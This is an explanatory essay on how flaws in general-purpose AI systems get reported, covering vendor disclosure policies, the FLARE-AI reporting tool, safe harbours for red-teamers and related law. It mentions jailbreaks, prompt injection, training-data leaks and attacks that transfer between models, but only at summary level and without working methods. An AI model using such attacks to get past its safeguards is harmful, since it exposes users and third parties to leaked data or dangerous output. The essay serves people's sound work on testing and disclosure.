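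Many smaller companies have no channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), of the University of Edinburgh, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took the vendors from the market research company Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI. They looked for each vendor's policy on its website, in standard security-contact files, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

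They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 8% of the companies that provide models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms, so the overall 36% is a poor guide to the best-known chatbots.

A company with a reporting channel may still not want reports about AI. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many times these policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

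| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Theft of the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Most vendors took no position on jailbreaks and hallucinations, and the few that did usually excluded them. Some vendors accept reports of AI flaws even though their policies don't mention them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not cover AI.

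Piao and colleagues also collected the vendors' reasons for exclusions. Eight wanted clearer evidence of a security impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five objected that such flaws could not be reproduced reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. One of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That is reasonable if someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not if the chatbot helps someone make a weapon, because that could harm other people. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept this, since both have offered bounties for universal jailbreaks on dangerous subjects.

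The exclusions cover much of what goes wrong in public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably over-represents newsworthy failures. Piao and colleagues also could not see the scope of private bounty programmes, and their survey ends in August 2025. Vendors were revising their policies quickly by then, so some of the gaps may have closed.

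### What to include and when to publish

A developer usually has to reproduce a flaw before repairing it, so it needs to know exactly which system the researcher tested. "Claude" can mean several models, each with different versions and settings, and people may use them through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that most reporting forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

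A good report of the GPT-3.5 leak would have given the model version, the date, the means of access, a few sample outputs with the personal details removed, and how many of the researchers' attempts produced a leak. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend reporting how often a flaw occurs for any flaw in a model's output, and contestants at DEF CON 2024 had to do so to prove a systematic flaw. Longpre and Appel also want reporters to name the policy that the flaw violates, which helps a developer decide who should deal with the flaw.

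AI researchers have no agreed waiting period before publishing a flaw. An example report in the FLARE-AI paper proposes disclosure within 30 days; it concerns outsiders who extracted part of some OpenAI models. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Anthropic says in its terms that it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But the same terms forbid researchers to reveal a vulnerability, or even its existence, without notice.

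A fixed waiting period would suit some flaws badly. Waiting a few months makes sense if the developer is building a filter that will protect everyone. It achieves much less for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair them. An early warning would at least let people using those copies add their own protection.

Companies may also fail to reply. The 2023 study that used machine translation on GPT-4, for example, reports no reply from OpenAI. A researcher who gets no reply has to choose between keeping quiet about a danger and publishing a flaw that may still work. People now either email developers privately and hear no more or shame them on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, and neither approach ensures a repair. In the Edinburgh survey, about two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI committed the vendor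 to a response time, compared with 31% of the others.

### Telling other developers

If one model leaks its training data, others trained in a similar way may do the same. Attacks in Gray Swan's contests often transferred between companies' models, so a report to a single developer can leave many users exposed. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, which means the finder has to contact each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to inform a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

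Developers stay silent partly because they compete with each other, and perhaps also because of antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed US bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

Software companies have long relied on intermediaries to handle reports of flaws. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University receives reports through a platform called VINCE, works out which vendors are affected and helps them coordinate repairs. It can also give a vulnerability a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and 32 others, calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI developers and legal protection for testers. It also proposes a similar centre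 for AI, which would pass reports to everyone affected, set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it.

FLARE-AI, which several of the same people released on 1 July 2026, is a partial version of this. It is a free, open-source website where anyone can report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The six required fields cover who is reporting, which system is involved, what type of flaw it is, what happened, when it happened, and what harm it could do. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields to give more detail. The website then produces a single machine-readable report that they can download or address to many developers, security agencies and databases.

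At launch, however, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes one connected route, VINCE, which the CERT centre's staff can use to alert other affected companies. This may be the most useful connection, because a person then checks which other companies have the flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports they receive. There seem to be no public figures on how many reports FLARE-AI has delivered since July, or how many led to repairs.

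### How terms of service deter testing

Reporting channels are of little use if researchers are afraid to look for flaws. A developer's usage policy lists what people may not ask its models to do, and breaking it also breaks the terms of service. The developer can then close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these terms prohibit independent testing for most of the sensitive flaws.

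Losing an account can stop all of a researcher's work on that company's models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Some researchers therefore chose milder subjects, waited to see what happened to others, or shared serious findings only with close contacts. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker said people also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

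This evidence is mostly anecdotal. The list of effects comes from informal discussions among the people who wrote the proposal and their colleagues, and Reid Southen co-wrote both the proposal and the source it cites for the suspensions. Nobody has counted the studies that researchers abandoned, and doing so would be difficult. But the threat is real, since even researchers who receive free credits from OpenAI or Anthropic remain subject to the usage policies.

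### Safe harbours on paper and in practice

Under the 2024 proposal, developers would make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith testing that follows the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, the proposal's options were to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or to give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

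More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief based on the proposal, reported that none of the seven leading developers it covered offered comprehensive protection. In July 2023, many prominent AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Most of the measures that followed covered security flaws, such as stolen data, and far fewer covered safety problems, such as dangerous advice.

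In January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne offered companies a standard text called the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. They cannot decide alone whether research was in good faith, and they cannot withdraw the protection afterwards.

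The text covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Suppose a travel company adopts it for a booking assistant that runs on another developer's model. If a tester gets the assistant to reveal customers' bookings, the tester has the travel company's promise, but the model's developer has promised nothing. GitHub, the code-hosting company, deals with a similar problem in its bounty programme. It passes details of a report to an affected third party only after telling the researcher and getting that party's commitment not to sue.

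Adopting HackerOne's text also does not change which products or flaws a programme covers. A company could display the badge and still reject reports of jailbreaks, although the researchers who sent them would have some legal protection.

Adoption of HackerOne's AI safe harbour is hard to measure. HackerOne (2026) named no adopters in its announcement, and no public count seems to have appeared since. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found HackerOne's older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, on 171 of the 590 programmes pwnkit could see in May, or 29%. pwnkit makes testing tools and keeps its raw data private, so this figure is only a rough guide. The AI version has probably spread less widely, because companies must opt in to it, while HackerOne now turns on the older one by default for new programmes.

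### What the law protects

A company's promise binds only that company. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, someone who shows that a chatbot repeats ethnic stereotypes has not clearly found a security flaw. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) objected in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. The Justice Department's policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

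*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the disclosure project Disclose.io, reviewed ten bills on advanced AI in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

The bills could still affect researchers indirectly. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and developers were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner has allowed. An authorised test is not an attack under that law, but a developer may still block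 it.

European law focuses more on how companies receive reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure, and that the AI Act provides for reporting of incidents involving high-risk systems. These duties fall on companies, so they may give a researcher somewhere to send a report without settling whether the testing was allowed.

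Some evidence is illegal to hold, whatever a company promises. If a tester gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material, even saving the image to report it may be a crime. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI study gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI includes a question about such material at the start, does not accept the material itself, and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

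### Misuse, overload and flaws without a patch

Developers have little reason to oppose the legal safe harbour for fear that criminals caught misusing a model will claim to be researchers. HackerOne's definition of good faith requires testers to avoid harming people and excludes extortion, so a criminal who has already used a model for fraud would not meet it. A company also loses little by giving up lawsuits against people who followed its rules and told it about a flaw.

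The objection is stronger against protecting researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers rely on suspensions to stop attackers who keep probing a safeguard, and a criminal's early attempts can look exactly like a researcher's. Approving researchers in advance would help, but the approving institutions might favour people they already know, which is one of the problems the proposal was meant to solve. An appeal after suspension seems the better minimum, because it keeps the safeguard working and is open to anyone. The company would have to answer within days, since a three-month wait would in effect be a ban.

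Easier reporting could also overwhelm developers with weak or repetitive reports. The judges at DEF CON 2024 had this problem when they offered a bounty for single prompts. A tool like FLARE-AI could make it worse, because 1,000 people who each send one report to 12 organisations create 12,000 reports to read. pwnkit found that 23% of the HackerOne programmes it covered had paused submissions, though it is unclear how many did so because of overload.

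The designers respond by making reports easier to sort. FLARE-AI includes early questions about whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and its standard format should help recipients detect duplicates automatically. Requiring evidence of how often a flaw occurs would also discourage people from reporting a single strange reply. These measures are sensible but largely untested. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues watched security researchers file trial reports and improved the form as a result, but they leave its effect on sorting speed and the number of reports to future research.

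The hardest problem is that a flaw in a model often can't be fixed completely. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and after it is retrained to refuse one request, a slightly different request may still work. OpenAI has given this as a reason for excluding such flaws from its ordinary bug bounty. In the GPT-3.5 case, blocking the unusual request would close that route to the data but leave the data in the model.

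This is a good reason not to promise a bounty for every jailbreak, but developers still have reason to accept reports of them. A developer can often limit the damage outside the model, for example by filtering personal details from its answers or requiring an agent to ask before it sends an email. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through a dedicated channel, even if they exclude them from rewards. A developer that received many reports of the same unfixable weakness would learn which uses of the model are too risky to offer, and other companies could learn this too if the developer shared the reports.
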